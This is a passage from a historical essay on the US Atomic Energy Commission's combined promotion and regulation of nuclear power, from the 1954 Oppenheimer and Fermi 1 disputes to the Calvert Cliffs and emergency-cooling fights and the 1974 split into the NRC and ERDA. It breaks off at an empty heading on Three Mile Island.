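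After the Democrats won control of Congress in November 1954, they could not stop the AEC from signing the Dixon–Yates contract, but they threatened to nullify it the following year. Lyndon Johnson, the Democrats' Senate leader, said he expected it to get "a quiet burial", according to Time. The administration eventually backed out. When Murray's term ended in June 1957, Eisenhower chose not to reappoint him, according to Time. Murray had fought Strauss on several other issues too, so the contract may not have been the reason. But for-cause protection does not cover reappointment, so a commissioner who wants a second term has to keep the President's goodwill.

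### The Oppenheimer decision

On 29 June 1954, after a security hearing, the commission voted 4 to 1 to deny its best-known former adviser, Oppenheimer, access to restricted data. According to the Atomic Energy Commission (1954), Strauss, Murray, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell voted against him, and Smyth voted to reinstate his clearance. Murray wrote his own opinion instead of signing the majority's.

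The commissioners had the power to decide who could see restricted data, and nobody overrode them. They used that power while Senator Joseph McCarthy was accusing Oppenheimer of disloyalty. Senator Clinton Anderson, a Democrat on the Joint Committee, held it against Strauss that he refused to support Oppenheimer against those charges. It is unclear from the votes whether the majority gave way to the political climate or shared the suspicions about Oppenheimer. Party doesn't explain the votes, since Murray sided with Strauss on Oppenheimer in the same year that he fought him over Dixon–Yates.

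The first commissioners had behaved differently in 1948, when they let Condon keep his clearance after the House Un-American Activities Committee had called him "one of the weakest links" in atomic security. His case was easier because he was marginal to the atomic programme and the commissioners had concluded that his accusers had no new information. But the removal clause was the same in both years, and although it allowed commissioners to resist a public campaign against a scientist, it didn't ensure that they would want to.

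### The Joint Committee or the President?

*Government of the Atom* (Green and Rosenthal, 1963) is the best-known account of how the Joint Committee, in effect, controlled the AEC. Green and Rosenthal's 1961 study described the committee as a "legislative-administrative hybrid" that made executive privilege, the President's claim to keep advice confidential, almost meaningless. Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that the boundary between the committee's decisions and the commission's was "shadowy and blurred". According to the trade magazine *Power*, the AEC also used the committee as protection against the White House. The commission's attempt to exempt the committee from Truman's order on personnel files fits this account.

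Most of the evidence for this view comes from after 1954. Strauss tried to withhold information from the committee, arguing that he was the President's confidential adviser, and the conflict lasted until he turned down a second term as chairman in June 1958. The committee confirmed his successor, John McCone, only after he promised to follow its approach. Green and Rosenthal themselves describe the committee as relatively passive until late 1949 and date its most forceful period to 1955–1958.

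Before then, the committee had limited influence over weapons. One scholar whom the Congressional Research Service quotes lists the decision to build the hydrogen bomb among the achievements credited to the committee. McMahon's pressure hurried the AEC into sending Truman its divided report, but the Joint Chiefs also wanted the bomb, and no member of Congress sat on the special committee that advised the President. Truman also disappointed McMahon that autumn by refusing to ask Congress for extra money for new weapons plants, so the AEC had to start the expansion with $30 million from its existing funds.

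Chief Justice Roberts's argument that insulation from the President makes an agency more obedient to Congress is therefore about half right for these years. The Joint Committee influenced commissioners' terms, access to money and what they had to disclose, but the President decided what weapons they would make.

The commission had the most freedom in matters that neither the President nor the committee cared much about. It let its field offices grant security clearances, and it replaced the wartime system of reimbursing contractors with one that advanced them money and required monthly accounts. In 1948 Wilson rejected an industrial adviser's plan to reorganise the staff. These choices affected thousands of workers and some of the country's largest companies, but they are weak evidence that the legal protections worked, because nobody powerful had tried very hard to change the outcome. Matters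 that were ordinarily routine could also become strategic, as a power contract did when the White House wanted one.

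## One agency promotes and licenses nuclear power, 1954–1966

Until 1954 the government owned every American power reactor, so the AEC had no reactor companies to regulate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and run reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel. The commission then had to encourage this industry and protect the public from its hazards, while still making the country's nuclear weapons.

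The United States had enough electricity when it began promoting nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that officials feared Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would build practical power reactors first. After the hydrogen bomb, they also wanted to show that atomic energy could do some good.

Private utilities were in less of a hurry because they expected nuclear plants to cost more than coal or oil plants, although Strauss had spoken in 1954 of electricity "too cheap to meter". In January 1955 the commission offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise some of their own research and waive its fuel charges for seven years if they would pay for the plants. By August five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build nuclear plants.

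The commission was pleasantly surprised, but the Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build reactors itself. In July 1956 the Senate passed a bill by Albert Gore and Chet Holifield ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants, and the House rejected it by 203 votes to 191. The commission therefore had to win over hesitant companies while its overseers in Congress threatened to have the government build the reactors if the companies were slow. That doesn't look much like regulatory capture, because there was hardly an industry yet that could have captured the commission.

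### Rules for a hesitant industry

The commissioners worried more about regulating too much than too little. In 1955 Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". President Eisenhower also wanted minimum regulation. For the kind of licence the early power reactors received, the Act called for no more regulation than public safety required. Commissioners who agreed with the President and Congress had little need for insulation from them.

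Harold Price, an AEC lawyer, led the writing of the rules and then ran the Division of Civilian Application, which both issued licences and helped companies enter the nuclear business. When the staff who evaluated reactor hazards joined his division in 1955, they were a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year the group had fourteen professionals.

Price's first draft of the rule on fissile material required licensees to keep double-entry accounts, take inventories and follow detailed rules against theft. The commissioners thought this too strict, so he removed the requirements. He argued that companies would guard the material in their own interest because it was "more valuable than gold". Strauss objected that an enemy could secretly collect enough for a weapon and would not be deterred by American criminal law. Strauss's argument seems stronger, because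 a company would lose only the value of the stolen material, which could be used to destroy a city. But Price promised inspections, the general manager warned against interfering with private business, and the rule was adopted as Price had rewritten it.

Other rules were stricter. In 1954 the AEC asked Congress not to make it license the people who operated reactors, but the Joint Committee insisted on licensing. For radiation exposure, the AEC adopted the limits of the National Committee on Radiation Protection, a group of outside experts. When that committee cut its limit for workers to an average of 5 rem a year (a rem measures the biological effect of a dose), the AEC followed, although many commenters on the draft called the cut unnecessary. This is modest evidence that an agency promoting an industry can also regulate it strictly. The AEC gave up little, since Libby had assured Strauss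 that its own operations already stayed within the new limit.

### How a reactor got its licence

Before applying, a company usually held long informal meetings with the AEC's staff, who pointed out problems it should solve first. Its application included a hazards summary report, which described the reactor, the site, the accidents that might release radioactive material, and the measures to prevent or contain them. The hazards staff reviewed the report, while other divisions checked the company's finances, technical competence and fuel needs.

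The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, carried out its own review. It grew out of a committee that the physicist Edward Teller had chaired from 1947, which some of his friends called the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". Teller's committee asked reactor designers to imagine the worst possible accident and guard against it, and then its members tried to think of a worse one.

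The commissioners received both sets of advice and decided whether to grant a construction permit. If they did, the company spent several years building the plant and supplying missing information. It then submitted a final hazards report, and the staff and the ACRS reviewed the plant again. Finally, the commissioners decided whether to grant an operating licence, which allowed the company to load fuel and start the reactor. Congress borrowed this two-step procedure from the Federal Communications Act of 1934.

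Before a plant could operate, the commission had to find that it would provide "adequate protection", the standard that every NRC licence must still meet. For a construction permit, the AEC's rules asked only for "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk. Neither standard was numerical. Rogers McCullough, the chairman of the ACRS, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The commission probably could not have set a meaningful number, because several of the proposed designs were untried and there was little operating experience. Without one, decisions depended heavily on who was judging and what other goals they had.

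Outsiders had little chance to test that judgement. They could ask for a hearing, but the AEC did not open the staff's safety analysis, the ACRS's reports or its own meetings on applications to the public. Opponents usually did not know enough to object until the commission had issued the permit.

### The Fermi 1 reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build the plant later known as Fermi 1 at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The company wanted a fast breeder reactor, which uses fast neutrons to turn uranium-238 into plutonium at least as quickly as it uses up its fuel. Liquid sodium, which can burn in air and explode in water, would carry away the heat.

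Part of the core of the AEC's small breeder reactor in Idaho melted during an experiment on 29 November 1955. The scientists knew this might happen and had taken precautions, but the operator misunderstood an order and began shutting the reactor down by the slower of two methods. The event lasted about two seconds. Analysts later attributed the melting to fuel rods that bowed as they heated, which sped up the chain reaction.

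The ACRS reported on the Detroit proposal on 6 June 1956. It knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at the site, but it found "insufficient information" to give assurance that the company could run it there without public hazard. It wanted proof that the chain reaction would slow down as the core heated, and that the containment building would survive if melted fuel collected and restarted the reaction. It doubted that the answers would arrive before the company wanted to start operating, unless the AEC did much more research. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on breeders, belonged to the more optimistic minority. He was about 95 per cent confident that research would settle the questions, and he put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50 per cent.

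The AEC did not publish the report or send it to the Joint Committee. Its conclusions came out later that month because the House Appropriations chairman, Clarence Cannon, accused the company of having no real plan to build. Strauss, anxious to show progress, replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he meant to attend, although the commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray disclosed the ACRS's conclusions while arguing for more research money. He also described the report to the Joint Committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson.

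The Joint Committee asked for a copy of the report. The AEC offered one on condition that the committee keep it confidential, and the committee refused. Michigan's governor also asked for a copy, and the AEC turned him down, calling the report an internal document.

The AEC's staff was more optimistic than the ACRS, because the company had promised to run tests that would answer the committee's questions. On 2 August the commission approved a "conditional" construction permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do". He said that waiting for reasonable assurance might delay "a very important program", and that the majority thought the chances of resolving the questions were very good.

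Three labour unions then challenged the permit on behalf of members who lived and worked in the area. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, the AEC held formal hearings and upheld its decision in 1959, but the federal appeals court in Washington set the permit aside. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that Congress had intended a step-by-step process, so the commission could wait to make a definite finding of adequate protection until the company applied to operate the plant. The commission did not need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city, and the Court declined to assume that the commission would exceed its powers at the second step.

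This is a sound reading of a two-step statute, but it gives little weight to money already spent. A second review protects the public only if the reviewers are prepared to refuse. The company had the plant under construction by 1958, so refusing at the second decision would mean idling a finished reactor that the commission's own programme had sponsored.

The AEC later licensed the plant to operate. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and nobody was hurt.

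People often cite Fermi 1 as proof that one agency cannot both promote and regulate. Vance's explanation is the strongest evidence for that view, because he openly weighed a gap in the safety case against the needs of the programme. Walker and Wellock conclude that the commission's wish for an advanced plant outweighed the ACRS's reservations. They worked on the NRC's history staff and based their account on Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), which the NRC reissued, so their criticism of the NRC's own predecessor carries some weight.

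It is less clear that a separate regulator would have refused the permit. The staff supported it, the ACRS had pointed to gaps in knowledge more than to a known defect, and the Supreme Court found the procedure lawful. The 1966 accident only partly vindicates the committee. It showed that the core could melt, but the cause was a blocked coolant channel, not the instability that had most worried the committee in 1956. A separate regulator would have had less reason to keep the report from Michigan's governor, and the AEC's secrecy seems to me harder to defend than the permit.

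The critics had mixed motives too. The Joint Committee's Democrats had been demanding faster progress, preferred government reactors to private ones and disliked Strauss. Murray had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". But Strauss could not silence Murray and Eisenhower could not dismiss him for dissenting, so his protected seat as a commissioner probably helped make a safety warning public.

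### Who would pay for an accident

Companies that built reactors also wanted to know who would pay if one failed. By 1956 American insurers had formed pools that together offered about $60 million of liability cover for each plant, four times the most they had offered any other industry. Reactor companies said this was not enough. Consolidated Edison, which was building Indian Point near New York City, would not load fuel until the liability problem was solved, and in 1957 General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago.

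The AEC asked Congress to cover all damage above the insurers' limit, since nobody could estimate the worst case reliably and a ceiling might not fully compensate victims. Anderson, a former insurance executive, wanted a ceiling because he doubted that Congress would sign a "blank check". He settled on $500 million, which James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had suggested as the halfway point between nothing and a billion dollars.

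Libby's testimony in May 1956 seemed to support Anderson. He estimated that the complete release of radioactive material from a fairly small reactor would cause $50 million to $200 million in property damage. But he had measured reactors by their heat, and plants turn only part of their heat into electricity. In June the AEC sent corrected figures showing that damage could reach $900 million for a plant producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, the size of Dresden, but Anderson did not change his ceiling.

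In March 1957 the AEC published a fuller accident study, WASH-740. In its worst case, a large reactor near a city would release half of its radioactive material. The study estimated that this could kill about 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. WASH-740 described such an accident as extremely unlikely, but there was almost no operating history from which to calculate the odds.

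Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in August 1957. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million of claims, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. The Act capped the liability of the plant's owner, designers and suppliers at the total, $560 million. Congress could vote extra money but did not promise to. If claims exceeded the cap and Congress added nothing, claimants would have to share the $560 million. In the worst case in WASH-740, that would cover about 8 cents of each dollar of property damage, with nothing left for the dead and injured.

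Holifield had argued in 1956 that if hard-headed insurers would not cover the whole risk, the public should not have to bear it either. The insurers' caution is weaker evidence of danger than he supposed, because they had no accident record to base a price on. But his point about incentives is a good one, since a company whose losses are capped has less reason to prevent the worst accidents. The AEC's proposal would have protected victims better than the final Act, but it would not have strengthened companies' incentive to prevent accidents. Walker and Wellock call the Act regulatory, because it insured the public, but "largely promotional in motivation".

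### Repairs inside the commission

Anderson responded to the Fermi 1 affair by adding three reforms to the insurance bill. They established the ACRS by law, required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licensing cases, and made public hearings mandatory for every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

Publication was probably the most useful of them. The ACRS had spoken frankly in 1956 even though its members served part-time and could only advise, but the commission had been able to keep their letter private. After 1957 the commissioners could still reject the committee's advice, but they had to do it in public. The committee still needed some distance from the agency. In late summer 1956 McCullough had become Price's deputy director for hazards evaluation while still chairing the ACRS. This troubled some members because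 he was now involved in both of the reviews that were supposed to check each other.

Two further changes separated the regulatory staff and the hearings from the promoters of nuclear power. In 1961 the AEC removed its regulatory staff from the control of the general manager, who also ran the reactor development programme, and made Price director of regulation, reporting to the commissioners. In 1962 Congress authorised the AEC to have three-member licensing boards, each with two technical experts, hold hearings and make initial decisions. Congress also stopped requiring a hearing before an operating licence was issued if nobody asked for one. The commissioners could still review a board's ruling, and they remained responsible for both promotion and safety.

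Congress could have split the agency instead. Members of the Joint Committee had considered this in 1954 and decided that two agencies would compete for the same few experts and might work against each other while the technology was still immature. After the Fermi 1 dispute, Anderson asked his staff to study the question again, and they advised against a split, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Their advice was reasonable, since McCullough's double job suggests that such people were scarce, and much of what the regulators knew about reactor accidents came from the AEC's own laboratories. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) still recommends the 1954 framework, with its single federal regulator, as a guide for AI.

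The regulators did not control that research, even though they worked in the same agency. They could ask for safety information, but the division that developed reactors ran the experiments. The argument that trained people were scarce also weakened as the industry grew. By 1962 six sizeable power reactors had begun operating, and companies and universities were training people who had never worked on the weapons programme. Congress still kept promotion and licensing in one agency until 1974.

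## Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, 1967–1975

Few people outside the AEC worried about its two jobs while only a handful of reactors were running. In the second half of the 1960s, utilities unexpectedly rushed to buy nuclear plants. Walker (1992) points out in *Containing the Atom* that this boom, known as the "great bandwagon market", came at almost the same time as environmentalism became a major political cause.

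The chemist Glenn Seaborg chaired the AEC through the 1960s. In 1971 he co-wrote a book predicting that nuclear power would soon be cheap and abundant enough to speed the development of poor countries. Two years earlier, the freelance writers Richard Curtis and Elizabeth Hogan had warned that one accident might kill tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of Americans. Readers who took that warning seriously had little reason to trust Seaborg's agency to judge the risk. Supporters of nuclear power also criticised the AEC sharply.

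### More reactors, bigger reactors

The number of nuclear plants, including those that utilities had only ordered or announced, rose from 104 in fiscal year 1969 to 247 in 1974, according to a table in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill that split the agency, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The plants were also getting much bigger. Dresden, one of the largest of the first generation, could generate 200 megawatts, but by 1974 the AEC assumed in its forecasts that a typical plant could generate about 1,000.

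Over the same five years the AEC's spending on regulation rose from $9 million to $54 million, much faster than the number of plants. The committee still called the regulatory division, which had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees, "weak and undernourished", because the agency spent about six times as much on developing civilian reactors. The spending comparison is loose, since building an experimental reactor costs far more than reviewing someone else's design. The $9 million spent in 1969 is more troubling, because it came to less than $90,000 for each plant when a plant cost about $500 million and the staff had to judge designs larger than anything yet in operation.

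The committee expected the country to go from 43 reactors to 1,000 by 2000. The forecast was about ten times too high, but senators who believed it had good reason to want a larger regulator quickly.

### Gofman, Tamplin and the radiation limit

In October 1969 two scientists at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued that the agency's radiation limit for the public was far too high. The limit allowed the population an average exposure of 0.17 rem a year on top of natural background and medical X-rays. They calculated that if every American received that dose, about 17,000 more people would get cancer each year, and they later raised the estimate to 32,000.

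If about 200 million Americans each received 0.17 rem, their combined dose would be 34 million person-rem, so 17,000 cancers implies one cancer per 2,000 person-rem. Scientists could only infer such a rate from people who had received much larger doses, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that harm stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, so a tiny dose to everybody would still cause many cancers. Nobody could prove this assumption or rule it out.

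The AEC replied that the whole population would never receive close to 0.17 rem, because nuclear plants released only a small fraction of what the rules allowed. That was true, but it did little to justify the limit, since plants that easily stayed far below it could meet a lower one at little cost. Gofman and Tamplin wanted the limit cut to a tenth. In 1971 the AEC proposed design guidelines that would limit the dose at a plant's boundary to about a hundredth of the existing limit for an individual. The next year a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that exposure at the full population limit would cause several thousand cancer deaths a year. That was well below Gofman and Tamplin's figures, but the committee also thought the limit needlessly high.

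The AEC therefore moved towards its critics' position while still attacking their arithmetic. Livermore later cut most of Tamplin's staff. The two men called this retaliation, which the laboratory denied. Whatever the reason, outsiders saw a scientist lose most of his staff after embarrassing the agency that funded his work. In 1970, President Nixon moved the power to set general environmental radiation standards to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the AEC lost part of its regulatory role four years before Congress abolished it.

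### Calvert Cliffs

Baltimore Gas and Electric was building two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay. Local opponents worried about the warm water the plant would discharge into the bay. The AEC had long maintained that it could regulate radiation hazards but not heat, and a federal appeals court had agreed in 1969. But the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major action and to take those effects into account in its decision.

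The AEC's new rules met this duty on paper. The environmental statement accompanied the application, but a licensing board did not have to consider it unless somebody raised an objection. If the AEC had announced the hearing before 4 March 1971, fourteen months after the law took effect, nobody could raise objections about non-radiation effects. The AEC would also accept other agencies' certificates on matters such as water quality instead of weighing those effects itself. For plants that already had a construction permit, it would not act on environmental effects until the company applied for an operating licence.

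In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected all four rules. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the commission's reading made a mockery of the Act. On the last rule, he pointed out that changes to a plant become very expensive once it is finished. The same objection applied to the Fermi 1 permit, where the Supreme Court had been willing to rely on the second review.

The AEC feared that full environmental reviews would hold up plants that the country needed for electricity. This is fair but not conclusive evidence that it put the nuclear programme first, because regulators with no programme to promote also resist duties outside their expertise. The court had told the AEC's staff, who were nuclear engineers, to weigh effects on fish. The ruling applied to every pending application and added to the licensing delays of the following years.

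### Schlesinger's referee

James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, replaced Seaborg as chairman weeks after the Calvert Cliffs decision and chose not to appeal it. In October 1971 he told a meeting of nuclear industry leaders in Florida that the AEC existed to serve the public interest and should act as a referee, and that the industry should fight its own political and commercial battles. He did not apologise for the AEC's past protection of the industry, which he thought had been the right policy when the industry was young.

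The speech surprised its audience but did not change the agency's duties. The commissioners who were now supposed to referee also ran the country's largest reactor development programme. The policy rested on Schlesinger's view of the chairman's job, so it could end when he left in early 1973 to run the CIA.

### Emergency core cooling

Nearly every reactor that American utilities ordered was a light-water reactor, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam and escapes. The chain reaction then stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7 per cent of full power. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so just after shutdown its core would still produce about 200 megawatts of heat with nothing to carry it away. A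 plant of Dresden's size would produce about a fifth of that.

Thin tubes of a zirconium alloy hold the fuel. At around 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, the alloy starts to react quickly with steam, which releases hydrogen, adds heat and leaves the tubes brittle. If the temperature keeps rising, the fuel melts. The emergency core cooling system is a set of tanks and pumps designed to flood the core with water before this happens.

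The AEC had counted on the containment building to hold whatever escaped from the reactor. In 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen of the Oak Ridge laboratory recognised that the molten core of a very large reactor might breach the building. From then on, public safety depended on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. No emergency cooling system had been tested in a real accident, and engineers relied on computer models to predict how one would behave.

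An AEC contractor in Idaho tested emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971 on a small model reactor with electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel. The operators drained the model as though a pipe had broken and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel held the water back, and most of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

This result was alarming, but it did not show that the same thing would happen in a power plant, because the model was tiny by comparison and its water channels had a different layout. The AEC was already building a larger experiment to settle such questions, a small working reactor in Idaho called the Loss of Fluid Test. According to the NRC, designing and building that reactor raised doubts about emergency cooling and led to the hearings. The reactor did not run its first test with nuclear fuel until 1978, after dozens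 of large plants had started up.

The AEC responded in June 1971 with interim criteria, written quickly and without a public hearing. The criteria required companies to show by calculation that their fuel tubes would stay below 2,300 degrees in a pipe-break accident. The AEC hoped this would protect public confidence and keep licensing on schedule, but one of its licensing boards then announced that it did not know enough about emergency cooling to approve new applications. Opponents of other plants could use the same argument, so the AEC opened a single national hearing on the criteria on 27 January 1972. The hearing ended on 25 July 1973, after about six months of sessions.

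The Boston-area Union of Concerned Scientists led the questioning for the critics, but the most damaging witnesses came from the AEC's own staff and laboratories. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, of the regulatory staff, had warned before the interim criteria came out that the calculations were too uncertain to be a clear basis for licensing. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge also doubted the criteria, and named colleagues who agreed with him. These witnesses objected that the AEC could not show that the cooling systems would work; they did not claim that the systems would fail. The ACRS had told the AEC nearly the same thing about Fermi 1 in 1956.

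Some laboratory scientists also blamed the way the AEC paid for research. Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development division, controlled most of the money for safety experiments. He gave priority to the breeder reactor, which he regarded as the next generation, over the light-water tests regulators needed.

The long hearing improved the rule. In December 1973 the AEC issued somewhat stricter final criteria, which lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and capped how much of each tube could react with steam. Of the three disputes, this one gives the strongest reason for separating the regulators from the promotional side, whose priorities had determined what the regulators could know. It also shows that AEC employees could contradict the agency in public and have some effect on the outcome.

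### A split that came with the energy bill

By the early 1970s the AEC was "falling apart", according to a congressman quoted in NRC (2014). But the bill that abolished it began as a plan for energy research. In 1971 Nixon asked Congress to merge seven departments into four. One of the four, for natural resources, would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research, while the AEC kept its laboratories and regulators. The Senate Committee on Government Operations held hearings on the proposal but took no further action.

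Nixon tried again in June 1973, proposing an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) that would bring federal work on coal, nuclear, solar and other energy under one head. ERDA would be built around the AEC's laboratories and scientists. Moving them would leave only the AEC's regulatory staff, which Nixon proposed to keep under five commissioners as the Nuclear Energy Commission. The plan would have created an independent regulator largely as a by-product of consolidating energy research.

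Arab oil producers began their embargo in October 1973. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to pass the ERDA proposal without waiting for the more controversial department. The committee noted that oil imports had grown by a third in a year. Officials said the country needed an organisation to run a five-year, $10 billion research programme, and they didn't want a quarrel over the Interior Department to delay it.

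The oil embargo explains the timing of the split better than the safety disputes do, but those disputes explain why nobody wanted to move the regulators into ERDA with the rest of the AEC. The AEC itself recommended that President Ford sign the bill abolishing it. A budget office memorandum to Ford, in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), lists consolidating energy research as the bill's first purpose and separating nuclear promotion from regulation as its second, calling the separation "a reform long sought by many groups".

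Chet Holifield, who had tried in 1956 to make the AEC build more reactors, sponsored the bill in the House. The bill went through the Government Operations committees, which handled the organisation of the whole government, rather than the Joint Committee.

### What the witnesses wanted

The Senate committee heard witnesses on seven days between December 1973 and March 1974. They included Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had recently taken part in the emergency cooling hearings; Anthony Roisman, who had argued the Calvert Cliffs case; and Harold Green, the co-author of *Government of the Atom*. Most witnesses favoured the bill. The NRC's history records that supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed on the need for separate agencies. Supporters had a practical reason to agree, because an AEC licence could not reassure people who thought the AEC was on the applicant's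 side.

The main and more familiar argument for the split was that the AEC's job of developing nuclear technology conflicted with its job of regulating it. The committee also argued that the commissioners spent most of their time on weapons and reactor development, and so had handed almost all regulation to a single director, whereas commissioners responsible only for regulation could supervise licensing themselves.

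The theft of bomb material worried the committee as much as reactor accidents did. An internal AEC study had found the protection of privately held material "entirely inadequate", partly because reactor safety got more attention. Harold Price had dropped detailed safeguards from the rules in the 1950s. The committee now expected American reactors to produce 600,000 pounds of plutonium a year by 2000, and the AEC conceded that skilled terrorists could make a credible bomb from 44 pounds. The forecast assumed the same thousand reactors, most of which were never built, but the safeguards were already weak.

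Environmental and citizen groups feared that ERDA would favour nuclear power over other energy sources, because it would draw about 84 per cent of its staff and 90 per cent of its budget from the AEC. They also wanted a stronger regulator than the administration had proposed. In March the committee called the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, back to answer them. It then amended the bill to forbid ERDA to give any technology "unwarranted priority", and to reserve at least 7 per cent of civilian energy research money for each of ERDA's non-military branches until Congress set a policy for non-nuclear research.

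The old worry that a separate regulator would lose touch with research remained. The administration proposed leaving safety research with ERDA and letting the regulators help set its priorities. The committee thought this would preserve the regulators' old dependence on the developers, so it gave the regulator its own research office and a right of access to ERDA's laboratories. It approved the bill 10 to 0.

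### The Energy Reorganization Act

Before Ford signed the bill on 11 October 1974, Congress debated how new the regulator should look. The administration's bill would have renamed the AEC and let its commissioners stay on without a new Senate vote. The title of the conference report, the House of Representatives' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), still refers to a Nuclear Energy Commission. The Senate committee wanted a Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission. The final act, the U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), created a Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though a clause near the end still requires an audit of the "Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission".

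Like AEC commissioners, the NRC's five members served five-year terms and could be removed only for cause. Congress added a rule that no more than three could belong to the same party, but exempted any AEC commissioner whom Ford moved to the NRC until that person's existing term ended. The chairman had much less power than today's chairman. He spoke for the commission and saw that the staff carried out its decisions, but he had one vote and the same access to information as the other members.

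Congress set up three offices, one for reactor regulation, one for the safety and protection of nuclear materials, and one for research. The Senate committee had wanted nobody between the offices' directors and the commissioners. The final Act added an executive director for operations, but barred him from preventing the three directors from reporting directly to the commission. This was a sensible precaution after the Rosen and Colmar affair, though it did not protect the engineers who worked under the directors.

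Congress dropped or weakened some of the Senate committee's stronger proposals. The committee had wanted commissioners to include experts in reactor safety, health and environmental science, but the final Act required only that they be American citizens. Congress dropped a duty to supply technical studies to citizen groups that challenged licences. It kept civil fines for company officers who knowingly failed to report serious defects, but not the criminal penalties in the Senate bill. It also gave the NRC fifteen days, instead of five, to tell the public about an abnormal event at a plant.

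ERDA got the rest of the AEC: the laboratories, nuclear promotion and the weapons programme. A single administrator, who had no protection from dismissal, ran it. Congress told him to study, with the Secretary of Defense, whether the weapons work should move to the Pentagon, which reopened the argument of 1946 for a year. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), ERDA began work on the same day as the NRC and became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977.

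### What changed and what carried over

The clearest change was in the mandate. The NRC had no reactor programme of its own to protect. ERDA, which now promoted nuclear power, needed NRC licences for its demonstration reactors, including the breeder, and for its stores of high-level waste from licensed plants. But most of ERDA's weapons plants stayed outside the NRC's authority, and ERDA continued to regulate them itself.

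Some elements of promotion remained in the law after the split. The NRC still worked under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, whose purposes include the use of atomic energy for the general welfare. Stein reads the NRC's mission as a duty to enable nuclear technology as well as to protect the public, and notes that it cannot refuse a licence to a reactor that meets its requirements. Congress also told the new commission to survey the country for sites that could hold clusters of nuclear plants, even though the commission was supposed to have no interest in how many were built.

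The budget change was smaller than it looked. The Senate committee expected the operating budget for regulation to rise from $54 million to $125 million, but $53 million of the new total was for safety research, most of which the AEC's non-regulatory side had been managing. The regulatory staff would grow from 1,400 to 1,923, but the AEC had already asked for 1,745. The budget office expected the NRC to have about $140 million, compared with $4.2 billion for ERDA. Congress instructed itself to keep the NRC's funding in line with the industry's growth, though a later Congress could ignore that instruction.

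The staff moved to the NRC with a year's protection against demotion or loss of pay. Every rule, permit and licence carried over too, and Congress ordered hearings already under way to continue as if the Act had never passed. A company with an application under review in January 1975 would have dealt with the same engineers, applying the same "adequate protection" standard in the same two steps. Ford also drew some of the leaders from the AEC, choosing William Anders, a commissioner and former astronaut, as the first chairman and Marcus Rowden, the general counsel, as another member.

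This continuity was deliberate and reasonable, because utilities had billions of dollars in half-built plants and the country was short of energy. But the people who had written the interim cooling criteria and defended the Calvert Cliffs rules kept their habits when they changed employers, and a separate agency could only give them different incentives. Congress seems to have expected results to take time, since it gave the Comptroller General, who audits federal agencies for Congress, five years to report on the new commission's performance. The accident at Three Mile Island happened about ten months before his deadline.

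## Was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission captured by industry? 1975–2019

The AEC's most obvious reason for going easy on reactor owners was that it had a reactor programme of its own to promote. The 1974 split removed that conflict, so if it had caused most of the leniency, the leniency should have faded at the NRC. From the late 1970s, critics, including some who worked at the NRC, said the leniency had continued and accused the new commission of serving the companies it licensed.

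To show capture, a critic has to find a pattern of decisions that fall short of adequate protection and trace it to the industry's influence, because overwork, confusion and honest technical error also produce weak decisions. The influence is usually harder to prove than the pattern. Companies seldom have to threaten a regulator that relies on them for most of what it knows about their plants, so there may be no letter or meeting that documents the influence.

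### Three Mile Island

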